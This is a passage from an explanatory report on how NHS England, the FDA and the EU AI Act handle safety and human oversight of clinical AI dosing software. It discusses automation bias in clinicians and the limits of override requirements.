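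NHS England also acknowledges that the standards don't adequately address the new risks of AI. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them identified gaps, including AI governance and interactions between complex systems. The groups also wanted stronger monitoring after deployment and considered the current ways of enforcing the standards insufficient. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page. For now, a completed safety file shows that a manufacturer or hospital has considered the hazards it lists, but not that clinicians will catch the software's errors.

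In the United States, the first question is whether the software is a medical device. It falls outside that definition only if it meets all four criteria in the statute, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. The noradrenaline system would probably fail at least two. One requires that the software not analyse a pattern from a measuring device, and the FDA counts repeated or continuous measurements as a pattern, though not a single blood pressure result. Another is the condition of independent review described earlier. The FDA considers such review unlikely to be possible when a decision is urgent, because clinicians don't have enough time. The FDA lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device.

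The FDA's reasoning is relevant to conflicts. It warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared, and that urgency makes this worse. The FDA cites only one paper for this, from a 2004 conference. In the experiment with pathologists described earlier, time limits made the errors larger but not more frequent, which only partly fits the FDA's claim about urgency. The FDA also recommends that software tell clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A warning that the cuff and the monitor disagree would fit this recommendation, but the guidance is not binding.

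The FDA doesn't regulate software as a device if it falls outside the device definition, but that exclusion doesn't mean the software has passed a safety test. Leveson and colleagues note that most other American health IT doesn't have to be designed or certified for safety. Clearance of a device doesn't establish the third or fourth claim either, because manufacturers often obtain it by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better.

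Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit about human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop it. The noradrenaline system would probably count as high-risk, because European device law generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs treatment.

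These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them by a year. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply to high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Negotiators considered moving medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk rules but decided against it.

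The content of the duties may still change. A new paragraph, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows several requirements, including those in Article 14, to be limited where product law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission must adopt further rules on this by 2 August 2027. It must still issue guidelines on risk management, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

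Even when fully in force, Article 14 would ensure only that clinicians can override the software, not that they override it for the right patients. The physicians in London were free to stop every unsafe dose but would have let 17% of them through. A manufacturer could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without knowing how often clinicians would use the button correctly.
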